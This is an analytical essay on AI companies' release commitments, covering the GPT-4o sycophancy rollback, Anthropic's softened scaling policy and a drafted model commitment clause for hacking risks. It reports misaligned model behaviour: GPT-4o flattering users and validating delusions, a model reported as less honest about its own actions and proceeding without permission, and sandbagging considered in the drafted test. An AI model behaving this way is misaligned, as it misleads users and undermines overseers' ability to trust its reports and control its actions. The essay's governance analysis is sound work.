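The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a good test of the principle because it involved none of the catastrophic risks that OpenAI's framework covers. GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

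OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tends to favour agreeable answers. The new version did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of its users with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, it had no launch test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

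OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but later reporting suggests that the warning was clearer than that. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone had found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it because it did well on engagement. The Times article, which the Khaleej Times republished as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cites four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily.

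One can read the episode as a success for iterative deployment. Real use exposed the problem within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update and published an account of its mistakes. It learned how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, to consider a trial phase with volunteers, and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results were good.

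On the other reading, OpenAI knew of doubts about the update and still tested it on hundreds of millions of people. The release mostly confirmed what some testers had already noticed. If the update had seriously harmed only one in 10,000 weekly users, it would have harmed 50,000 people.

The second reading is more convincing about the launch, and the first is more convincing about what followed. OpenAI had already done a limited release, the A/B test, before the full launch. It failed because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. A larger or longer test might only have produced stronger evidence for launching. Testing whether the model agreed with users when they were wrong could have exposed the fault at far lower risk.

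This was not strictly after-the-fact cover. In its account, OpenAI didn't cite iterative deployment to defend the launch, and the reason it gave, that users liked the update, seems to have been the real one. But a less candid company could have used the principle as cover by describing the same four days as proof that its method works, without mentioning the testers.

The promise to block launches over behaviour may have had some effect. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had become less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. In 2025 OpenAI had overridden concerns about the same kind of fault. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives the company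 credit for cancelling the release but objects that a private company should not make that decision. Iterative deployment would have supported releasing the model to a few users to learn more. To decide against release, OpenAI had to apply some standard for deception, whether or not it had written one down.

### Staying at the frontier to do safety research

The argument that a careful company must build the most capable models to make AI safe has a similar gap, because a company can study a model without selling it. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That is plausible, since the failures of its long-running model appeared only after it had built the model. But OpenAI found those failures through internal use. The connection between selling models and studying them is financial, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2020 when it said that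 commercial products help pay for its safety work.

Alexander gives a stronger version, which he calls the race argument. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. The careful developers can use that lead only once, and safety researchers would learn more from two extra years with nearly dangerous models than with primitive ones. So the careful developers should move at full speed now and slow down later. Alexander doubts that leads last, since competitors matched OpenAI's models within months. He also doubts that a company will give up its lead once its models have become far more lucrative.

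The argument can justify release from any position in the race, because a company that is ahead can say it must protect its lead and one that is behind can say it must catch up. To make the argument testable, a company would have to state how much of its lead or revenue will go to safety and at what point it will slow down. OpenAI once made a promise of this kind when it committed 20 percent of its computing power to its team working on the long-term control of AI. Nolan recounts that about six people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never kept that promise. They could say the company had fallen short because the promise included a number.

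### Turning the principle into a commitment

A company could make iterative deployment a real constraint by deciding four things before each release: what it wants to learn, what it will measure, how long it will wait, and what result would stop the next step. This is a form of pre-registration. OpenAI came fairly close to doing this with GPT-2, and it could have done the same for the GPT-4o update.

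| To settle in advance | GPT-2 before its final stage, 2019 | A possible version for the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do larger versions mislead more readers or attract more misuse? | Does the update agree with users when they are wrong? |
| Measure | Credibility ratings, partners' studies, signs of misuse | Share of false or harmful statements that the model endorses, compared with the current version |
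| Waiting period | "A few months" | Two weeks with volunteers |
| Result that stops the next step | Not fixed, though findings or misuse "could change" the plan | A rise of more than five percentage points |

The five-point figure is invented, and with no agreed standard, OpenAI would have had to pick its own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists making such criteria consistent across developers as an unsolved problem. But even an arbitrary figure, if published in advance, would have obliged OpenAI to delay the update or explain why it was overriding its own rule.

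The length of the waiting period should depend on what the developer is trying to learn. Excessive flattery was obvious within days, but emotional dependence on a chatbot might take months to show. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that staged releases have no standard timetable and that substantial research into social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. In August 2026 OpenAI made its largest training run wait for evidence from smaller ones, but it didn't announce what evidence would have been too weak for the run to go ahead.

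No list of questions can anticipate every surprise, and surprises are a major reason to release in steps. A company can cover some of them with a default rule, such as not widening access while an expert tester's concern remains unexplained. A tester's comment of "slightly off" would have triggered that rule. Many false alarms would trigger it too, and each would take up the company's time.

Software engineers already accept a version of this tradeoff. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes how they can try an update on a small share of real traffic, with automatic rules for accepting or reversing it. Stricter rules delay useful improvements, so the survey suggests applying them mainly to AI systems whose tools can do serious damage, and using looser rules for assistants that can only read. The GPT-4o update caused harm through conversation alone, so a company that judged releases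 only by the power of their tools might have approved it with little scrutiny. The strictness of the rules should also depend on how many people will use a model and what they rely on it for.

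## The dispute over whether binding promises distort judgment

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, arguing that the promise had been making the company's judgment worse. Critics of loose commitments, by contrast, usually want companies to make stricter ones.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public pledge not to train or deploy any model that could cause a catastrophe until the company's protections made the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has no such pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

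| | Before | From 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Protections already in place (ASL-3) | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by states | Expected at the next level, though never fully defined | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Model able to replace a junior researcher | Written case that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | Threshold removed |
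| Reporting | Mainly a system card for each new model | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Future safety work | Required levels of protection | A public Roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models make its own contribution to the risk look small. These requirements preserve some of the warning that METR wanted a company to give when using an escape clause.

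Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic is about to have a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no one else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise would apply in a close race that includes one careless company.

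thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about releases were left, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what a good argument is. Williams and Freund were more sympathetic, partly because the company had not lowered any safeguard it already used.

### Karnofsky's case against the old promise

Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for the change a month later and led the rewrite. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He therefore has inside knowledge of the old policy and a large stake in how people judge the new one.

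Karnofsky's argument starts with what Anthropic would have had to do if it admitted that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. People generally understood the old policy to require the company to protect its models' weights against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without halting development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a policy research institute, that calls the highest level of such security "currently not possible".

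Karnofsky says there was enormous pressure to conclude that models fell below the thresholds and that safeguards were on track, because the opposite finding would have been so damaging. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His account favors the change he wanted, so it needs some independent evidence. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey provides a little. Anthropic had questioned only the employees whose answers implied more risk, as one would expect from people under this kind of pressure.

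Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have achieved much, because of what he calls the grey zone, in which a company can show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky expected a company that paused on this kind of evidence to look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

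Uncertainty about whether the risk is high or low is a weaker argument against acting than it first appears. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. It accepted this uncertainty because the protections were manageable. The next level was different mainly because its protections were more burdensome.

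### Goals that a company can reach

Karnofsky's main evidence that a policy can work without a threat of years of delay is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. Researchers developed classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, largely because the old policy required strong protection against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons.

Engineers had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and persuade the companies that resell Anthropic's models to use the same protections. Most of these people had other priorities and reported to different managers. Karnofsky believes the published goal got them to cooperate, although he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

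The policy did less well on security. Some employees thought that ASL-3 required protection even against skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a weaker standard, which he thinks the company would probably have met without its most ambitious new controls. He worries that the focus on theft of weights drew effort away from many duller improvements. His account supports the innocent explanation for Anthropic's decision to narrow the standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, but it also shows that the company had defined its promise badly.

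Karnofsky saw little of the same urgency for the levels above ASL-3. The goals were so remote that teams could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope the thresholds would not be reached soon. He concluded that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable, and that people given an unreasonable requirement will try to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose.

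Anthropic says it also considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Defining them that way would have been close to a textbook case of after-the-fact cover, and openly dropping the promise was better.

### The critics' replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, objects to what Anthropic led people to believe about the policy. He recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied up so that he could not follow the Sirens. In Habryka's view, a company has not committed itself to pausing under a given condition if it can change the condition at any time. He thinks a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders would consider it a good idea when the moment came, and that the company should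 have described the policy as an internal plan published for transparency.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that he needed a year of hard work to get this revision through, so "at any time" is an exaggeration. However, outsiders could not see that internal resistance or know how much of it would remain when billions of dollars were at stake.

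Other critics said people had chosen jobs because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom.

The pressure that Karnofsky describes can also justify a different remedy, outside review. If a school pays its teachers according to their pupils' marks and the teachers start marking generously, the school can stop linking pay to marks or give the marking to someone else. Anthropic chose the equivalent of the first remedy for its risk assessments, and its critics can reasonably ask why it didn't choose the second. Karnofsky answers that suitable outside reviewers hardly exist yet, though Anthropic is experimenting with them.

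Critics also complained that Anthropic treats the lack of political support for strict rules as fixed, when its own public statements help shape that support. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to reverse the change.

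### Keeping, suspending or dropping the promise

Williams and Freund compare three things that Anthropic could have done:

- It could have kept the promise and actually paused when its safeguards weren't ready. By its own account, it would then have fallen behind less careful companies and lost much of its influence on safety.
- It could have kept the promise until it became too costly and then used the escape clause. This would have encouraged it to understate the risk its models added.
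- It could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency instead.

They prefer the last of these because it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a commitment that the company won't follow. They reacted negatively at first, but changed their minds partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

Karnofsky considered waiting and using the escape clause, and doesn't think that would obviously have been wrong. But he feared that nobody would react, and that other companies would learn they could abandon such promises without consequences. He also thought staff could not work towards two incompatible plans, one built around achievable goals and the other around whatever would make the risk very low.

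The comparison leaves out the possibility of a smaller promise that Anthropic would have kept. Williams and Freund suggest two themselves: minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals, and board approval before the company deploys a model above a certain capability. Neither would have required Anthropic to stop for years.

Now that Anthropic has dropped its pledge never to release anything too dangerous, it can no longer use that pledge as cover for a release. But it can now cite a Risk Report, whose conclusion its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the reports include information the company would rather not publish.

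### Promises that become unattractive to keep

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why even a sincere planner may abandon a good plan, a problem economists call time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants to stop people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People build anyway because they expect that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them. The government has learned nothing new and its aims are the same, but the announcement was useful only for discouraging builders, so it serves no purpose once the houses are there.

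A promise to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose that in 2023 such a promise brings a company 30 units of benefit in trust and recruitment. The company also has a 40 percent chance of one day having to pause, which would lose it 50. The expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20, so the promise is worth making, with an expected gain of 10. But by the time it has to pause, the company has already received the 30. It would lose 50 by pausing but only, say, 15 in reputation by dropping the promise, so it drops the promise. If everyone had foreseen this, nobody would have trusted the company, and it would have missed the expected gain of 10 because it was free to change its mind.

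If the pause would cost 100 instead, the expected cost is 40, and the company should not make the promise even if it could bind itself. Karnofsky takes roughly this view of the old policy's higher levels. Time inconsistency is therefore a reason to make promises harder to escape, but only if they were worth making.

Anthropic's case was partly time inconsistency and partly learning. The company learned that its tests gave less clear results than it had expected. But competition was already a known problem in 2023, when METR proposed an escape clause for it. Karnofsky writes that even when he first promoted these policies, he thought security against states would be unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon, and he expected companies to work something out later.

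The timing raises a similar doubt. Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached the threshold for replacing a junior researcher. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold. In Anthropic's favour, Karnofsky had started pushing for a change a year earlier.

Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, so that everyone would notice a departure from them, and institutions that made the rules slow to change. They suggested, for example, that new economic rules take effect only after two years. Anthropic can change its policy on the day it publishes the new text. A two-year wait would be far too long for AI, because a mistaken rule would stay in force for several generations of models. But a much shorter wait would still stop a company from rewriting a rule for a model it is about to release.

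### What the disagreement depends on

Suppose that ten future models will really be dangerous enough to hold back. Under a strict policy, pressure leads the company to admit this about only four of them. It keeps its promise in half of those cases, so it holds back two models. Under a softer policy, it admits the danger of eight. It then has no duty to stop, but it may still do so because it is embarrassed, or because its staff, its customers or a government object. The softer policy holds back more dangerous models if

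models admitted under the softer policy × share then held back > models admitted under the strict policy × share then held back.

With these invented numbers, the company would have to hold back more than a quarter of the eight. If it would never have kept the strict promise, the softer policy does better once it stops a single model. If the company is no more candid under the softer policy, that policy does better only if embarrassment stops models more reliably than the promise did.

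The two sides disagree about whether companies would ever have paused, whether companies are more honest about risk when being honest has milder consequences for them, and whether embarrassment is enough of a penalty. Events since February are relevant to all three questions.

### Whether anyone would have paused

Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Less than six months later, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Outsiders mostly approved of the decision. In November, Anthropic itself paused the general release of new advanced models, although it had given up its general promise to do so.

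OpenAI also left the grey zone quickly, confirming its finding about Astra 25 days after first reporting it. It could do this because experts can safely let a model look for flaws in real software, whereas nobody can let novices try to release a pathogen. Karnofsky's argument is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

OpenAI's delay was also short; it released Astra within a month. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy might require the company to stop for years while its competitors continued, which no company has done.

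### Whether candour improves when it costs less

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed an 11-month gap in the company's use of its bioweapon classifiers and lowered a verdict it had given in February. Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

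A company interested only in cover probably would not have disclosed the gap in the classifiers. The new policy was less than six months old, so the gap must also have begun under the old policy, whose strict promise had not prevented it.

The evidence on automated AI research is more mixed. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. If so, Anthropic was too slow to recognise the crossing even though it no longer faced an automatic pause. Softening the policy does not remove a company's other reasons to play down a risk, such as protecting its reputation.

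On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lets the company find that the threshold is met if it observes or expects a doubling of progress and AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

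This is the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's prediction. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) notes that the announcement came as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and had a strong reason to avoid alarming anyone. Under the old policy, a finding that AI was dramatically speeding up its own development would have called for the security that Karnofsky thought unattainable.

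However, Anthropic may have been candid for reasons other than its softer policy. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already warned investors that its models might advance too quickly for adequate safety measures. Also, five days before the filing, Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding would have made it hard for Anthropic to deny that it was near a threshold defined by a doubling.

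The public still can't check most of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

### Whether embarrassment is penalty enough

Karnofsky expects that missing a public goal will embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. He has seen similar pressure at Anthropic. After it published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, employees who wanted to weaken a protection often heard from colleagues that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

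The Roadmap provides a better test, because Anthropic logs every change to it and Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Result by 19 October |
|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Launch unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met. Anthropic moved a deadline for follow-up work from 15 May to 30 September, then declared that work "broadly achieved" |
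| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March. Anthropic decided not to set a further goal |
| Check systematically that training and behaviour match the principles it publishes for Claude | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |

Anthropic postponed the security work ten days before it was due. It said it wanted to move people to a broader set of security improvements and had come to doubt that isolated computer networks were practical within a year or two. This is a plausible case of learning, and it fits Karnofsky's concern about neglecting duller work. When Anthropic declared the project broadly achieved, it acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description.

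The retired goal is more troubling. Anthropic had promised to test its arguments about its models' behaviour "thoroughly", and later admitted that it had tested them less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routine checks on a sample of its training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That may justify stopping the checks, but it doesn't explain the shortfall in testing. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date, saying that it wanted to reflect on which goals work best. It did at least publish the shortfall, so outsiders can hold it against the company.

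Embarrassment also does nothing to ensure that safeguards arrive before the capabilities they are meant for. Anthropic wrote in its Roadmap that AI might automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. When it declared the research threshold met in November 2026, its plan to record and monitor all critical development work was not due until January, and it had just retired its alignment goal. An if-then commitment would have obliged Anthropic to wait for the missing safeguards or openly break its word, whereas the new policy only required it to keep pursuing them.

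The jailbreak goal shows that a non-binding target can still test a company that defines success in advance. Anthropic had to show that its own method produced more substantial findings than the bug bounty. It compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers, and its automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. The system took one or two days, while people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic judged the results itself, but it could have missed the goal. In October it added a different kind of goal, to produce a policy framework for controlling the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. It will meet that goal if it publishes either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one.

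## Drafting a commitment that can be failed

The following clause is invented, but it resembles the weaker wording in many published frameworks:

> If a model may pose severe risk, we will consider appropriate safeguards.

A company could hardly break a promise to consider appropriate safeguards if a model may pose a severe risk. Almost any advanced model "may" pose such a risk and almost none certainly does, so the company can decide either way whether the clause applies. If it does apply, one meeting is enough to count as considering safeguards, and the company may decide that none are appropriate. The clause doesn't say how to test whether it applies, who decides, what exceptions are allowed or how it can be amended, so the company can settle all of these once it knows which answer it needs.

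A stronger version might look like the one below. It covers hacking, because experts can safely test how well a model breaks into computer systems. The numbers are illustrative, and a real company would have to justify its own.

> 1. *Threshold.* We consider a model dangerous if, without human help, it can break into 4 or more of the 20 well-protected systems in our test plan. To leave a margin, part 3 applies to any model that breaks into 2 or more.
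> 2. *Test.* Before anyone outside the company uses a model, our security team gives it 72 hours on each system, with our best tools and the version of the model that refuses least. If a run fails for technical reasons, or we find signs that the model underperformed on purpose, the result is inconclusive, and part 3 applies until a complete test shows that the model breaks into fewer than 2 systems.
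> 3. *Required action.* Outside the company, only testers may have access to the model until independent testers have spent four weeks trying to get past the safeguards on the version we plan to release, and have failed to break into any of the 20 systems with its help.
> 4. *Decider.* Our chief security officer, whom we name, decides whether we have met parts 1 to 3. Before the release, the officer signs and dates a statement of the results, the reasons for releasing the model and the strongest evidence against doing so. We publish it on the day of release. A launch date, expected revenue, the cost of waiting, what we might learn from the release and (outside part 5) a competitor's actions do not count as reasons. The officer may also hold back a model that passes the test.
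> 5. *Exception.* We may release a model that has not met part 3 if our testers can break into at least as many of the 20 systems with a competitor's model that is already on public sale. At least 30 days before the release, we tell the public, our staff and the government that we are releasing a model without the safeguards we promised. We also publish our evidence and our reasons for thinking this better than waiting. While the exception lasts, we pay a fifth of the model's revenue into a fund for repairing widely used software. After 90 days we meet part 3 or withdraw the model, and we cannot use the exception again for a year. It never applies to publishing a model's weights.
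> 6. *Amendments.* We publish every change to this clause or the test plan, with our evidence for it, at least 90 days before it takes effect. Changes that make the clause stricter may take effect at once, but changes that loosen it do not apply to any model whose training had begun when we published them. Training begins with the earliest run whose weights the model builds on.

A full framework would need similar clauses for other dangers and for theft of the model's weights.

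### The threshold, the test and the safeguards

The margin in part 1 allows for luck. A model at the danger level breaks into one system in five on average, but it may do better or worse in a single test. If its results on the 20 systems are independent, it has a 41 percent chance of breaking into three or fewer, and a clause that applied only if the model broke into at least four would miss it. Part 3 applies if the model breaks into at least two, so the clause misses such a model only about 7 percent of the time.

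This also causes more false alarms. A model half as capable, which breaks into one system in ten on average, would trigger part 3 in about 61 percent of tests. A larger test reduces both errors. With 100 systems and a trigger of 15, the company would miss a model at the danger level about 8 percent of the time and stop the weaker one about 7 percent of the time, but it would have to build and maintain five times as many systems.

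A margin also allows for improvement after the test, as users find better tools and methods. Anthropic's first policy had a numerical margin, a "6× buffer", which the company dropped in 2024, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. That is a good reason to expect any figure to need revision but a weaker reason to have no figure, because the company will still accept some distance from the threshold as safe, and outsiders won't know what it is.

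The test has to be hard enough for the model to fail parts of it. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), METR's policy director, Chris Painter, warns that company reports easily slip into exploring what a model can do in general. To support a claim that a model is not dangerous, developers have to give it harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail.

Under the weak clause, a company benefits from testing badly, because a poor test is less likely to find anything that calls for safeguards. Part 2 reverses this incentive by making delay the default when a test is inconclusive. The company can end the delay by finishing the test, or by meeting the safeguard requirement without settling how capable the model is.

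That default works only if at least one of these ways out is practical. In Karnofsky's grey zone, where tests are inconclusive, a company would have to put safeguards on every model near the threshold. If adequate safeguards don't exist either, the default could stop the company for years, as he feared Anthropic's old policy would.

Part 3 sets a measurable target for the safeguards but leaves the method open. Engineers may use classifiers, monitoring or something not yet invented, as long as the testers fail to get past the safeguards.

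### Signed reasons

Part 4 makes one person answerable for the judgment, because each member of a committee can assume that someone else checked the awkward result. Few frameworks have anyone suited to the job. Of the twelve Stelling and colleagues scored, only Anthropic's described a dedicated risk officer in any detail, and the median score on that measure was zero. An officer who reports to the chief executive is still under pressure to approve the launch, which raises the question of whether an insider should make the decision.

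The officer has to write the statement before the release because, in Tetlock's experiments, people judged more carefully when they knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves. Having to include the strongest evidence against release makes the officer look for facts that someone hoping to launch might overlook.

The list of reasons that don't count stops the officer from relying on a launch date to justify a release, though it can't stop the date from influencing anyone. If too little support for the release remains without the date, the revenue and the hope of learning from users, the officer's written justification will show it. The list also excludes the general arguments for iterative deployment, which would otherwise support releasing almost any model.

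The officer's discretion runs in one direction. Judgment alone is enough to hold a model back, but releasing one also requires the test results.

### Exceptions that cost something to use

An escape clause in a trade agreement lets a country suspend a promise, for instance by raising a tariff it had agreed to cut, without leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, built a mathematical model of these clauses. In their model, each government knows what political pressure it faces today but not what it will face later. A severe enough shock eventually drives one of them to abandon the agreement, unless an escape clause lets it accept a penalty, protect the affected industry for a while and then return to its promises.

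Whether a commitment holds depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose an AI company expects ten launches. Skipping its safeguards would gain it $10 million on one, $20 million on another, and so on up to $100 million. Abandoning its whole commitment would cost it $75 million in lost trust.

- If using the exception costs $5 million, the company uses it every time, and the promise restrains nothing.
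- If it costs $45 million, the company keeps its promise for the four least valuable launches and uses the exception for the other six.
- If it costs $150 million, the company never uses the exception, but it abandons the commitment at the first launch worth more than $75 million.

Rosendorff and Milner conclude that governments should agree on a moderate penalty, citing the record of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty. A country that used the treaty's formal escape clause owed compensation to the exporters it harmed, or faced retaliation. Governments used that clause only about 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They could protect an industry more cheaply by accusing foreign firms of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices. They had done so more than 2,000 times since 1970.

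Monetary agreements illustrate both extremes. The postwar Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates let a country devalue in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term that even economists could not define precisely, and countries often invoked it. Europe's later Exchange Rate Mechanism became steadily stricter about rate changes, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992.

These examples fit the theory without proving it. Other researchers think firms favoured dumping complaints because they were more likely to succeed than escape-clause petitions. Rosendorff and Milner reply that governments rejected those petitions because granting them was expensive.

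The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which governs members' emergency limits on imports, shows how to write such a penalty into a text. Most of the agreement's requirements have a counterpart in part 5.

| Requirement for a country that limits imports | Counterpart in the model clause |
|---|---|
| Give public notice, hear the parties affected and publish a reasoned report | Give 30 days' notice and publish the evidence and reasons |
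| Rely on facts, not "allegation, conjecture or remote possibility" | Test a rival's model that is already on sale; a forecast is not enough |
| Do not blame imports for harm that has other causes | Do not count a launch date or revenue as a reason |
| Try to agree on compensation with the exporters affected | Pay a fifth of the model's revenue towards repairing software |
| Stop after four years, or eight with an extension | Stop after 90 days |
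| Do not limit the same product again for as long as the last limit ran, and for at least two years | Do not use the exception again for a year |

The ban on quick reuse makes a company consider whether it might need the exception more later. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, modelled governments that each privately know how much pressure they face, and found that such a ban can leave them all better off. Similarly, only the AI company itself really knows how badly it needs a launch.

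A burdensome exception fails if an easier way out is available. Governments often pressed foreign exporters to limit their own sales of cars, steel or semiconductors instead of using GATT's escape clause. The new agreement banned these arrangements, as the WTO explains, and set time limits on measures taken under the escape clause. It also made the clause easier to use by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years in some cases. An AI company may find it easier to reinterpret the test or amend the policy than to use the exception, so part 5 would achieve little without parts 2 and 6.

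The comparison with trade has limits. Countries watch one another's tariffs, can retaliate, and tolerate each other's exceptions because they may need one themselves. An AI company that makes a promise to the public has no such counterpart, so the penalty has to come from publicity, staff, customers and the payment. Published weights also can't be withdrawn the way a tariff can, so the exception doesn't cover publishing them.

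Public notice could also help governments respond. Painter thought it very likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because someone else had. He most wanted to avoid companies continuing to pretend that they were managing the risk. He argued that if several of them openly said they no longer could, governments might know how to solve the problem. METR's original escape clause also required a company to call for government intervention, though Painter acknowledged that nobody had settled what would count as such a call. The model clause omits this requirement because a company could satisfy it with one letter.

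Anthropic's current policy is a partial example of a commitment that can be failed. If the company decides that industry-wide risk is high but proceeds partly because its own models add little to it, its next Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and list what the company did to encourage regulation. But readers may see this only after the decision, and the policy sets no date when permission to proceed expires.

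### Amendments that come too late to help

Part 6 prevents a company from changing the clause to suit a model it has already started to build. The company can still loosen the clause for later models, but the 90-day delay gives staff, customers and critics time to object. Stricter changes can take effect at once because they rarely need this safeguard.

The definition of training matters because companies often build several models on the same original run. Without it, a company could loosen the clause, train an existing model for another week and call the result new. The definition can also be harsh, because a company that kept building on one run for two years would be bound by the old clause throughout, even if the change was sensible. It could still release a model in open breach of the clause and explain why.

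A company also has to publish evidence for each change, because outsiders may not be able to judge the change from a stated reason alone. In its changelog, Anthropic defended the May 2025 exemption for insiders by saying that relatively few employees could steal a model, but it gave no number.

A company could delete part 6, but that would be a loosening, so under part 6 the deletion would not apply to a model already in training. If the company applied it to that model anyway, it would be openly breaking its promise instead of complying with a new one.

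### Three scenarios

Suppose that one company has the weak clause, another has the model clause, and both are about to launch a new model.

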